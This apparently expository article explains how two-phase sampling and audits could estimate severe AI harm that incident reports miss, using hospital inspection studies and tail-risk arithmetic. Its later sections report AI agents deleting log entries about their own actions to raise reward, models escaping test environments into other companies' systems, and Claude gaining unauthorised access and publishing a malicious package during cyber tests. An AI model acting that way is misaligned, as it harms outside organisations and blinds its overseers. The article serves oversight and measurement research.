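# Two-phase sampling of AI incident reports: whether random audits can recover estimates of severe harm

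## The problem: estimating severe harm from incomplete reports

Two-phase sampling, also called double sampling, is a statistical method for estimating a quantity from incomplete records. An investigator gathers information that is easy to collect on many units, then information that is harder to collect on a random subsample of them. For AI incidents, the investigator first records whether the organisation behind an AI system reported a harmful incident. An audit then establishes whether harm occurred in each sampled case and how severe it was. The aim is to estimate how much harm AI systems cause, especially severe harm, even though the organisations that run them do not report all of it.

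### Incident reports and where they come from

An incident report is a statement by a developer or deployer, made to an authority or a database, that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The developer builds the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, uses it. *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's guide to terms, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard.

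Few organisations have a legal duty to report AI incidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rules as of May 2026 in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. The EU's AI Act sets reporting duties for "high-risk" systems and for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". California's law covers a handful of companies that build the most capable models. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, they have fifteen days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. A similar New York law takes effect in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that requires or even encourages AI-specific incident reports. Neither the EU nor California requires authorities to publish the reports they receive.

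Most public knowledge of AI incidents comes from journalists. The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers, who mostly send in news articles they happen to have read. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses language models to sort clusters of news stories. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AIID held 1,460 incidents and the AIM held 9,218. Some of the AIM's incidents were duplicates, because an article that appears more than four days after the others about the same incident can end up as a separate event.

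Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the two databases with a third, removed duplicates and arrived at 9,001 incidents since 2016. For 1,901 of them, they could compare the incident with what the companies involved had told the US Securities and Exchange Commission before and after it. Of these 1,901 incidents, the companies had reported fewer than 2%, and half belonged to a type of risk that the company never disclosed.

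That is weak evidence about incident reporting in general, because securities filings exist to inform investors and need to cover harm to outsiders only where it threatens the company's finances. More fundamentally, all 1,901 incidents were already public. The data exclude incidents that no journalist or company ever disclosed, so they can't show what share of all incidents companies report.

### What a count of reports mixes together

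Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count conflates at least three things: how widely people use AI systems, how often a given amount of use leads to harm, and how readily people notice and report the harm. As a rough formula:

*reports = amount of use × harm per unit of use × chance that a harm leads to a report*

If the count doubles, any one of the three may have doubled. They tried to separate the three for conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged the thoughts or failed to discourage them. A search of the AIID found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated the real numbers at about 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, using OpenAI's published figures on such conversations and data on chatbot use. Over the same period, conversations in which users sought such support tripled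 from about 4 million to 12 million. Entries therefore rose sixfold, while estimated bad responses rose by a factor of about 1.7 and bad responses per conversation fell by almost half.

These numbers are rough because they extend one company's data to every chatbot, and because only six of the twelve entries for 2025 describe individual people; the rest are safety tests or general warnings. Part of the gap also comes from how harm is defined, since a bad answer leaves little for a journalist to find unless someone is physically harmed. Even so, nobody could have inferred the fall in harm per conversation from the database entries.

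Public attention also distorts the counts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, notes that media interest in AI raises the number of AIID entries, while incidents that have become routine get less coverage. It suggests that under-reporting is probably the much larger effect. Databases also usually record the date of the report, which can be days or months after the event, so *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimates the typical delay and corrects the counts for it before looking for a trend.

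Corrections of this kind work best when the chance of a report is stable. They are harder when that chance varies between incidents, which is the case that matters most for severe harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its sources favour acute, legally visible events over slow harms such as emotional dependency. Companies deciding whether to report their own incidents may do the opposite and withhold the worst ones. Incidents can also be lost at several other stages between the harm and the record.

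### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that organisations run 100,000 AI deployments in a year, each with at most one incident. The AI causes mild harm in 4,000 deployments, and the organisations report 1,990 of these incidents. It causes severe harm, meaning a loss of at least $1 million, in 60 deployments, and the organisations report only 10.

| Invented example | Reported | Not reported | Total |
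|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0 | 95,940 | 95,940 |
| Mild harm | 1,990 | 2,010 | 4,000 |
| Severe harm ($1 million or more) | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| All deployments | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

A regulator sees the "Reported" column and, if it has a full list of deployments, the bottom row. A non-reporter is any unit on that list for which nobody filed an incident report, whether or not harm occurred. Nearly all of the 98,000 non-reporters here caused no harm, but 2,060 did, and in 50 of those the harm was severe.

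### What there is to estimate

Severity is the size of the harm from an incident, measured on one scale, such as money lost or people injured. The choice of scale affects which harms are counted. The OECD notes that financial loss is quantifiable, while reputational or psychological harm is harder to quantify. An estimate in dollars will leave out any harm that nobody has given a dollar value, even if the sampling is good.

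The severe tail is the set of incidents whose severity on a given scale is at or above a high threshold *t*. The simplest question is how many incidents it contains. In the example, it contains 60 when *t* is $1 million.

An insurer might instead want a high quantile, which is the severity that only a given small share of incidents reaches. In the example, 60 of the 4,060 harmful incidents reach $1 million, or about one in 68. Among the 2,000 reported incidents, 10 do, or one in 200. Anyone who uses only the reports will therefore underestimate the share of incidents that reach $1 million by a factor of about three.

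Total harm is the sum of all severities, and it can depend heavily on a few enormous cases. How heavily depends on the shape of the tail, which statisticians often describe with a Pareto distribution. In a Pareto tail, the share of severe incidents that exceed a size *y* is

*(t / y)^α*, for any *y* above *t*.

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Each time the size threshold doubles, the number of incidents above it shrinks by a factor of 2 to the power α. If α is 1, the 60 cases above $1 million would include about 30 above $2 million and 6 above $10 million. If α is 2, they would include about 15 above $2 million and, on average, fewer than one above $10 million.

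The effect on total harm is large. When α is greater than 1, the average severity in the tail is *t* × α / (α − 1). With α at 2, the 60 severe cases would cost $2 million each on average, or $120 million together. With α at 1.1, the same 60 cases would average $11 million each, for an expected total of $660 million. When α is 1 or below, the theoretical average is infinite, so in practice the average of a growing set of cases never stabilizes, because eventually a new case is far larger than all the earlier ones. An analyst has to check against data the assumption that harm from AI follows a Pareto tail.

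### Two naive answers

A regulator with only the reports might assume that no harm occurred where no report was filed. It would then count 10 severe cases, a sixth of the true number.

Or it might assume that the non-reporters resemble the reporters. Among the 2,000 reporting deployments, 10 had severe harm, or 0.5%. Applying that rate to the other 98,000 deployments adds 490 severe cases, for an estimated total of 500. That is more than eight times the true total of 60.

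The size of the error follows from a survey research formula in Carlson (2015), *Optimal Sampling Fractions for Two-Phase Sampling for Nonresponse in the Real World*. The bias from using respondents alone is the difference between the averages for respondents and non-respondents, multiplied by the share of non-respondents. Here the averages are 0.5% and about 0.051%, and the share is 98%. The bias is therefore 0.44 percentage points, which accounts for the 440 surplus cases in 100,000 deployments.

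The figure of 500 assumes that deployments that filed no report had severe incidents at the same rate as those that did. This is unlikely, because every deployment that filed a report had an incident to report. A more careful analyst would apply the 0.5% only to deployments where harm occurred. But even if she knew that there were 4,060 of those, she would estimate about 20 severe cases, a third of the true number. Deployers in the example report about half of mild incidents but only a sixth of severe ones, so knowing how many incidents went unreported isn't enough to estimate how many were severe.

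More reports of the same kind do not help either. The 2,000 reports are compatible with severe harm among none of the 98,000 non-reporters or all of them.

### Missing at random and missing not at random

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, set out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to be missing. One of the conditions is that the data are "missing at random". Writers have used this phrase inconsistently and not always clearly, according to *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013).

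The sense needed for incident reports is this. Data are missing at random if whether an outcome is missing depends only on things that somebody recorded. They are missing not at random if it depends on the outcome itself, even after allowing for what was on record. In symbols, let *R* be 1 if a deployer files a report and 0 if not, let *Y* be the severity, and let *X* be the recorded facts about the deployment, such as its sector. Missing at random means that

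*P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X)*:

once *X* is known, severity makes no further difference to the chance of a report.

The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates these terms with a weighing scale. If the scale fails more often on a soft surface, and someone recorded the surface each time, the missing weights are missing at random. If it fails more often under heavy objects, the weights are missing not at random, and the distribution of the remaining weights is distorted in a way that may be hard to recognise.

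Whether an analyst can correct for missing incident reports depends on why they are missing. Suppose hospitals report less often than shops and have more severe incidents, but within each sector deployers are equally likely to report mild and severe harm. An analyst who knows the sector can then correct the estimate by using each sector's reported incidents to estimate the severity of its unreported ones. But if hospitals are less likely to report incidents that injured more people, this method does not remove the bias. The analyst cannot tell from the reports alone which situation holds, because that would require knowing the severity of the unreported incidents.

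### Auditing a random part of the silence

Two-phase sampling addresses the problem by collecting some of the missing severities. Auditors start from a sampling frame, the list of deployments from which they draw their sample. They note which deployments filed a report, then randomly select some of the non-reporters and audit them. Each non-reporter has a known chance of selection, called its inclusion probability, which must be above zero (a requirement called positivity). Each audited non-reporter gets an inverse-probability weight, which is one divided by that chance, so a deployment with a one-in-a-hundred chance counts a hundred times. Most severities remain unknown after the audit, but they are missing at random by design, because a lottery with known odds determined which non-reporters were audited, whatever the deployers' reasons for not reporting.

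Kono (1950), in *Note on the double sampling method*, credits the statistician Jerzy Neyman with the first theory of two-phase sampling, in 1938. Milton Friedman and Sidney Wilcox had described to Neyman a survey of family spending in which a question about income was cheap but a full interview about spending was expensive. They would ask a large sample about income, group the families by their answers, and interview a smaller number from each group. Neyman worked out how large the two samples should be to give the most accurate estimate for a fixed budget. In 1946 Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz applied the idea to people who do not answer surveys. Their method was to mail out questionnaires, then send interviewers to a random sample of those who did not reply. They assumed, as *Sample survey theory and methods* notes, that almost everyone in this follow-up would respond. The American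 Community Survey has used their method, and Mather, Boulet and Brennan (2024), in *Subsampling for Non-response Follow-up in Social Surveys*, describe a recent Canadian trial of a generalised version. The follow-up can be small. In a mail survey of two states, which *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes, only 27% and 39% of people replied, about 53,000 in all. The researchers then drew 1,300 non-respondents at random, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got answers from more than 90%.

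Severe AI incidents are harder to estimate than survey answers because they are rare. In the invented example, there are 50 severe cases among 98,000 non-reporters, or one in 1,960, so an auditor who picks deployments uniformly at random will almost always find nothing severe. A screen can help. It is an inexpensive rule or classifier that auditors apply to every unit to guess which ones involved harm, so that they can audit the flagged units at a higher rate. A screen's recall is the share of harmful units that it flags. No realistic screen has perfect recall, so it would miss some of the 50, and the units it doesn't flag need some chance of being audited too.

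## How reporting depends on severity

The invented example assumes that deployers report half of the mild incidents and a sixth of the severe ones. If severe incidents were as likely to be reported as mild ones, a regulator would still undercount them, but it could learn the shape of the severe tail from the reports it had. Whether severity lowers the chance of a report, raises it or makes no difference depends partly on who does the reporting and on where incidents drop out of the reporting process.

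### Where incidents drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe how incidents reach a public database as a funnel with six stages. Someone must be able to detect the harm (detection), recognise it as an AI failure (attribution) and create a record that survives (recording). The record must reach someone who reports it (disclosure), the database must pick up the report (capture), and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident (scope). An incident must pass every stage to enter the database, so the chances multiply. If nine in ten of the incidents that reach each stage pass it, only 53% enter the database.

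Mengesha and colleagues discuss biases related to visibility, incentives, media interest, language and the victim's ability to speak up. They do not treat severity on its own, so its effect at each stage must partly be inferred.

Severity mostly makes an incident easier to detect, attribute and record. A death or a large loss is hard to overlook, and it tends to bring in investigators and leave records that the deployer doesn't control. Mengesha and colleagues include a fatal autonomous vehicle crash, investigated by a regulator, among their examples of incidents with a high chance of inclusion. But harm that is large in total can still go unnoticed if it is spread thinly across many people. Their example is a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No single victim can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the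 company eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern. Attribution can also become harder when the victim was already in danger, because the AI is then only one of several possible causes.

Severity is most likely to reduce the chance of a report at the disclosure stage. A deployer that reports a small error risks some embarrassment, but one that reports a death may give a plaintiff evidence. Governments also withhold information, and Mengesha and colleagues mention terrorism-related incidents that authorities suppress for national security reasons. However, victims who have lost a relative or a fortune have more reason to sue, and a lawsuit makes the incident public unless the parties settle confidentially first.

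Severe incidents are also more likely to be captured, at least in databases that depend on the press. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue in *Scheming in the wild* that news stories favour incidents that are novel or emotive, centre on a person, or involve significant, measurable harm such as a death. At the scope stage, a legal duty to report often applies only above some threshold of harm, which excludes mild incidents.

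The overall effect of severity on reporting therefore probably differs between news databases and companies' own reports. The best evidence on whether fear of liability outweighs all other factors in companies' reports comes from medicine.

### What inspectors found in American hospitals

Inspectors at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) have twice measured how much harm hospital reporting systems miss. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) gives the first results. The inspectors sampled patients rather than reports. In October 2008, hospitals discharged 999,645 people covered by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older Americans. The inspectors drew 785 of these patients at random and excluded five whose hospitals were under investigation.

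Nurses and medical coders first screened the records of the remaining 780 patients for possible harm and referred 420 cases to physicians, including any patient who had returned to hospital within 30 days. The physicians then read those records in full and identified 302 harms. They classed 128 as adverse events, which mostly meant a longer stay, permanent harm, an intervention to save the patient's life, or death. The other 174 were temporary harms, which needed treatment but did no lasting damage.

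After the physicians had identified the harms, the inspectors wrote to the 195 hospitals involved. They described each event, asked whether an incident reporting system had captured it, and requested documents as proof if it had. They got answers on 293 of the 302 harms. Because the physicians had worked independently of the hospitals' reports, a hospital's failure to report an event could not keep it out of the study.

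Hospitals had captured 40 of the 293, or about 14%. Severity made almost no difference:

| Harms in the 2012 study | Number | Captured | Share captured (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary harm | 169 | 24 | 14.2% (9.4–20.8%) |
| Adverse event | 124 | 16 | 12.9% (8.3–19.6%) |

Chance could easily produce a gap this large between the two rates (p = 0.74). The intervals are also hard to reconcile with a threefold drop like the one in the invented example. Even if hospitals had captured 20.8% of temporary harms, a third of that would be about 7%, which is below the interval for adverse events.

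However, the "adverse event" group includes both deaths and hospital stays that lasted a few days longer than planned. The cases relevant to severe harm are the 18 that ended in permanent disability or death, and hospitals had captured two of them. The Hospitalist's *Most Adverse Events at Hospitals Still Go Unreported* (2012) instead gives two of 12 deaths, while the inspectors' report has only the combined figure. Both figures could be right if hospitals captured two deaths and none of the permanent disabilities.

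Two in 18 is 11%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 35%. If hospitals captured the most serious harms at the same rate as temporary ones, the expected number caught would be two or three of the 18. At a third of that rate, it would be about one, but hospitals would still catch two or more about one time in five. The study is therefore too small to show whether hospitals capture the most serious harms as often as temporary ones or much less often.

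Whether staff reported a harm depended more on its type than on its severity. Hospital administrators judged that staff had not considered 62% of all the harms reportable, sometimes because nobody had made a visible error or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were types of event that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Staff had reported all five falls that caused injury, but only one of 17 harms related to catheters, none of the 24 cases in which a patient received too much intravenous fluid, and none of the five cases of blood clots in the deep veins or lungs. Such clots can be more dangerous than falls, but they develop over days, whereas a fall happens at one moment and looks like an accident.

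Administrators said that 11% of all the harms went unreported because they were small or because staff had corrected them. That alone should make severe harms more likely to be reported than minor ones. Since the two capture rates were nearly equal, something probably held back reports of serious harm as well. Very ill patients may suffer more complications that staff expect, or staff may fear blame. The inspectors' data can't separate these explanations.

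The study has two other limits. The inspectors warn that some hospitals may have captured an event but failed to say so, because two years had passed or because they worried about confidentiality and liability. That would make capture look rarer than it was, perhaps most of all for severe events. Physicians also read only the records that the first screen had flagged, and nobody could find a harm that had left no trace in a medical record. We can therefore learn little from the capture rates about incidents that nobody wrote down.

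### The second round

The inspectors repeated the study for patients who left hospital in October 2018. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) describes a random sample of 770 Medicare patients. Nurses again screened the records for clues such as a note of a fall, and physicians reviewed the records the nurses flagged. The physicians found 299 harms. A quarter of the patients had suffered harm, about the same share as ten years before.

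In 2023 the inspectors asked the hospitals about each harm and got answers on 266. They published the results in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had captured 94 of the harms, or 35%, and missed 49%. The inspectors could not tell whether hospitals had captured the other 16%. The share missed had therefore fallen from 86% to 49%, but the share captured had risen by less, from 14% to 35%. The captured harms include some that staff did not report. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the 94, and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%.

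Severity again made no clear difference, and hospitals were no more likely to capture adverse events than temporary harms. They were more likely to miss harm from surgery and other procedures. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* also reports that some staff could not distinguish the event from the patient's underlying disease. This is the attribution problem in Mengesha and colleagues' funnel.

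These figures measure what hospitals record internally, through staff reports or other surveillance systems. An AI incident report to a regulator is closer to the external reports that hospitals must send to the government, which capture fewer harms. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) covers the 94 harms that hospitals knew about. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them, and hospitals had reported five. The inspectors counted "don't know" as not reported. In the earlier round, hospitals had reported only three of the 293 harms to state systems, although state rules required reports of 35.

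Federal rules covered nine of the 15 harms, all infections, and hospitals reported four of them. State rules, which often focus on the worst outcomes, covered eight, including two that federal rules also covered, and hospitals reported one. Five of those eight involved death or permanent harm. The reported case was one of these five, a patient whose blood-clot medication caused bleeding and permanent brain injury. Hospitals did not report the other four, which were two deaths and two cases of permanent harm. In one of the deaths, a patient with dying intestinal tissue had waited five days for surgery, and the hospital's staff couldn't confirm whether anyone had told the state.

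Eight cases are far too few to estimate how the chance of a report changes with severity. They do show that an event can go unreported even when the patient died, the hospital knew about the event and the law required a report. Nursing homes have a similar problem. They failed to report 43% of falls that led to major injury and hospitalization, according to a September 2025 finding listed in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events*.

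The hospital evidence only partly supports the premise that unreported harm is concentrated among severe incidents. It shows that hospitals capture severe and mild harms at about the same low rate, so they miss much of the severe harm. This makes audits worthwhile, but an auditor should not assume in advance that missing reports indicate severe harm.

AI companies may behave differently. Nurses filed most of the internal reports in the first study, and a nurse who reports an infection does not expect it to threaten the hospital's existence. An executive deciding whether to report a severe AI failure to a regulator may have much more at stake.

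### Evidence about AI incidents

Evidence on AI is weaker, because researchers have mostly started from incidents that were already public. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 such incidents with securities filings. They found that companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and attacks, but for 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to democratic processes.

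The labels cover the type of risk, who suffered the harm, where in the system's use it arose and which company was involved, but not how severe the harm was. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves, and without severity labels these could be either the mildest or the worst. A large harm is more likely to affect a company's finances, which is the test for disclosure to investors, but it is also the most damaging to admit.

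Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for incidents outside the news, in more than 183,000 transcripts of AI conversations and sessions that people had posted on the social network X. Between October 2025 and March 2026, they found 698 incidents related to scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. That is nearly half the 1,460 incidents of all kinds that the AI Incident Database held when Mengesha and colleagues wrote, even though the search covered only one type of behaviour over six months. The comparison is loose, because not every case of scheming does harm, but it suggests that many incidents never reach a news-based database.

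Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic cases, but this is only mildly reassuring because a firm whose AI agent has caused a large loss has little reason to post the transcript on X.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* comes closest to a claim about the tail, suggesting that the worst AI incidents are becoming more severe, from chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over wrongful deaths in 2025. This may be right, but the worst known incident can become more severe for other reasons. Lawsuits reveal deaths that might otherwise have stayed private. The largest case also grows as AI use grows, even if the distribution of severity stays the same. In a Pareto tail with index 1.2, ten times as many incidents would make the typical largest one about seven times as large.

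### Why reports alone cannot reveal the problem

If incident severity has a Pareto tail, the reports can look ordinary even when the chance of reporting depends on severity. A regulator may therefore see no sign of a problem, such as a suspicious shortage of large incidents.

Suppose that the share of severe incidents larger than *y* is *(t / y)^α*, as before. Suppose also that the chance of a report falls as severity rises:

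*chance of a report at severity y = r × (y / t)^−β*

Here *r* is the chance that an incident at the threshold *t* is reported, and β measures how fast that chance falls as severity rises. With β at 0.5, the chance halves each time severity quadruples.

The density of incidents at severity *y* is proportional to *y^−(α + 1)*, which is the slope of the tail formula. To get the density of reported incidents, multiply by the chance of a report:

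*y^−(α + 1) × y^−β = y^−(α + β + 1)*

This has the same form as the original, with α + β in place of α, so the reported severities also follow a Pareto distribution. The share of reported incidents larger than *y* is *(t / y)^(α + β)*. The tail of the reported severities is smooth and believable, but lighter than the tail for all incidents.

The error is largest for the rarest losses. One incident in a thousand exceeds a severity of *t × 1000^(1/α)*, which is $316 million if the threshold *t* is $1 million and α is 1.2. If β is 0.5, the reports have an index of 1.7, and an analyst who trusts them will plan for a loss of only $58 million. She will also put the average severe loss at $2.4 million instead of $6 million.

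These values of α and β fit the invented example, in which deployers report 10 of 60 severe incidents, if the chance of a report is about 24% at exactly $1 million. The expected numbers for a year are then:

| Invented example (α = 1.2, β = 0.5) | Incidents | Reported | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million or more | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| $10 million or more | 3.8 | 0.2 | 5% |
| $100 million or more | 0.24 | 0.004 | 2% |

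A loss of $100 million or more would happen about once every four years, but a regulator who relied on reports would hear of one about every 250 years.

More reports would make the estimate of α + β more precise but would not separate α from β. The regulator would see an index of 1.7 if α were 1.7 and severity had no effect on reporting, but also if α were 1.2 and β were 0.5, or if α were 0.9 and β were 0.8. In the last case, the average loss would be infinite in theory. β can also be negative. If journalists covered larger incidents more readily, α might be 2.2 and β −0.5, and the tail would look heavier in the reports than it is.

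The same arithmetic applies to the stages of the funnel, where the chances multiply and so their exponents add. If the chance of detection rises as severity to the power 0.3 and the chance of disclosure falls as severity to the power −0.8, the exponents sum to −0.5, so the combined β is 0.5. Opposite effects can also cancel, so the hospital finding that severity made no overall difference is compatible with strong effects at individual stages.

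Real reporting may not follow a constant β across the whole tail. If deployers reported all severe incidents with the same low probability, the count would be too low but the index would be right. Very large disasters may be impossible to hide, so the chance of a report could fall over the middle of the tail and rise again at the far end. Where severity makes reports more likely, the distortion is limited because the chance cannot exceed one, and above the size at which every incident becomes public, the reported tail matches the true one. If the chance falls with severity instead, the distortion has no such limit unless incidents eventually become too large to hide.

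Knowing the total number of severe incidents would not be enough to determine α either. Under this model, deployers report a share *r × α / (α + β)* of severe incidents. Suppose the regulator knew that this share was one in six and saw an index of 1.7 in the reports. Since *r* cannot be more than one, α must be at least a sixth of 1.7, or 0.28. If severity never makes a report more likely, α is at most 1.7. The average severe loss is $2.4 million if α is 1.7, but infinite if α is 1 or less.

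## Which list the auditors draw from

A regulator cannot learn how severity affects reporting from reports alone. An audit can help only if its sampling frame includes deployments that reported nothing, because a random sample supports conclusions only about the units on its frame.

### Auditing the reports themselves

The easiest list to audit is the set of reports that the regulator already holds. Auditors can remove false alarms and correct reports that understate the harm. In the invented example, the reports include ten of the 60 severe incidents. Suppose deployers described four of those ten as mild. The reports would then show six severe cases, and a perfect audit of all 2,000 reports would raise the count to ten but no higher, because the other 50 severe incidents are not among the reports. Auditing a random 500 reports and multiplying the number of severe cases by four would take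 less work and would also give ten on average.

The same limit applies to any check that starts from positive cases. Kolomiiets (2026), in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*, combined aviation accident records from 128 sources and used software to merge records of the same event. A random sample of 60 of the 3,441 automatic merges contained no errors, which puts the rate of wrong merges at no more than about 6%. But the sample could not be used to estimate how many duplicates the software had failed to merge, and Kolomiiets gives no figure for those.

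Companies' own case collections are narrower still. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people the company caught misusing its Claude models and, by its own account, covers the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. An auditor who verified every case would still not know what share of accounts cause harm.

The hospital inspectors avoided this problem by drawing patients from a list of all Medicare patients discharged from hospitals, instead of from incident reports. For AI, the nearest equivalents are lists of deployers, of deployments or accounts, and of transcripts.

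| Frame | One unit | Who would hold the list | What the list leaves off | Is harm visible in the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered deployers | A firm or public body | A regulator | Anyone with no duty to register | No, auditors must investigate the firm |
| Deployments or accounts | One system in use, or one customer account | Model developers and hosting companies | Open-weight models on private machines | Rarely, beyond complaints or odd patterns of use |
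| Logged transcripts | One recorded session | Developers, or deployers that keep their own logs | Deleted logs and sessions that nobody recorded | Sometimes |

### Three frames that include non-reporters

The value of a register of deployers depends on who has to register. The list of companies that make securities filings, for example, leaves out private firms, yet Allmendinger and colleagues found that OpenAI, a private firm, was linked to more incidents than any company on the list except Alphabet. The private firms with the next most incidents were TikTok, Anthropic and X.

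Firms also differ greatly in size. Suppose that one very large firm accounts for 25 of the 50 unreported severe incidents in the invented example, and that auditors give every firm a one-in-ten chance of selection. Nine times in ten they will miss the large firm and estimate about 25 unreported severe incidents. One time in ten they will include it and estimate about 275. Over many draws the estimates average the correct 50, but a regulator gets only one draw. Auditors can avoid this problem by always including the largest firms.

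A list of deployments is closer to what the regulator wants to know, and the invented example assumes that one exists, but Mengesha and colleagues found that data on deployment and use are non-existent or not public for most types of AI harm. The best substitute is probably a list of customer accounts from companies that develop or host models, if the regulator has the legal power to demand it. Accounts do not match deployments exactly, because a software company that supplies a chatbot to 300 clinics might have one account, and a hospital might use several.

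The largest gap in account lists comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer without an account with the developer. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that developers then have difficulty observing incidents at all. The missing users may include some of the most dangerous ones. The paper cites a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads.

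Weighting cannot fix such a gap. Suppose that 15,000 of the 98,000 non-reporting deployments in the invented example run open-weight models on private machines and appear on no list, and that 20 of the 50 unreported severe incidents happened there. If auditors checked all the other 83,000 non-reporters, they would find 30 severe incidents. Adding the ten reported incidents gives 40, and the regulator could not tell from the audit that 20 were missing.

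Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including firms that adapt or host a model as well as its original developer. Combining these firms' lists would fill some of the gaps, but some deployments would then appear two or three times and be more likely to be selected. Auditors would need to remove the duplicates or adjust the weights to account for them.

A transcript is the record of one session with a model. For an AI agent, which carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser, the transcript should also include the actions it took. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators need these activity logs and the agent's written reasoning to work out why an incident happened. Public databases usually have neither. Of the three frames, only transcripts allow auditors to look for harm without first asking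 the deployer whether there was any.

However, many sessions leave no transcript because some business customers insist that the developer keep none of their data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Monitoring software can check a session while it is running, but auditors cannot sample it later without a transcript.

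The transcripts that do exist can be incomplete. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, notes that the usual protections against tampering show that nobody altered a log entry after it was written, but not that every action was logged. Logging software loses records in ordinary use, and agents have deleted entries about their own actions, in some cases unprompted, when this raised their reward. In one of Theodoro's experiments, an agent took 86% of its 1,283 actions through a tool that runs many operations at once, and the logs recorded each batch as a single call.

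Auditors should also draw from the raw transcripts rather than from a list of those a company's monitoring has flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's safeguards did not run on about 133 million exchanges with people who were giving feedback on its models between May 2025 and April 2026. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the recording of flagged exchanges. A sample of flagged transcripts would therefore have missed all of these exchanges, although the company could still search their transcripts.

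### Anthropic's search of its transcripts

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched a frame of this kind. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test environment and gained access to the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then looked for similar events in its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into a simulated target.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first scan. It covered 141,006 test runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. In three incidents, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In one, it reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems then installed. By the time of the announcement,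 Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed the intrusion, so a regulator relying on victims' reports would not have heard from either.

The first list was incomplete. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, partly to disclose quickly, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The runs contained a fourth incident, from January.

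In September, Anthropic reported a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and records from the training of models. The search had two stages:

- Software checked all 481 million transcripts for traces of an internet connection, for example a web address or a public IP address, and flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%.
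- Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It identified the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This resembles two-phase sampling in that a quick check of every transcript determines which ones get a more intensive review. But here only flagged transcripts could be reviewed, and all of them were. The other 472 million or so had an inclusion probability of zero, which violates positivity. The search can support a count of incidents among the flagged transcripts, but it gives no estimate for the rest.

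The missing runs in July and the unreviewed transcripts in September are separate problems. The first was a gap in the frame, which Anthropic addressed by using a much longer list. A longer list cannot solve the second, because the screen may miss incidents however many transcripts it scans. Anthropic does not mention a random check of the unflagged transcripts in its account of the search. Such a check would give an estimate of what the screen missed, though the sample would have to be very large for events this rare.

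The screen flagged all four known incidents, which is some evidence that its recall is high. But with only four incidents, a 95% confidence interval for recall would extend down to about 40%, even if they were a random sample of all serious incidents. They were not a random sample, because Anthropic had found them by looking for internet access. The screen also had a narrow purpose, and an agent that destroyed data on an internal system without touching the internet might have left none of the signs the software was designed to detect.

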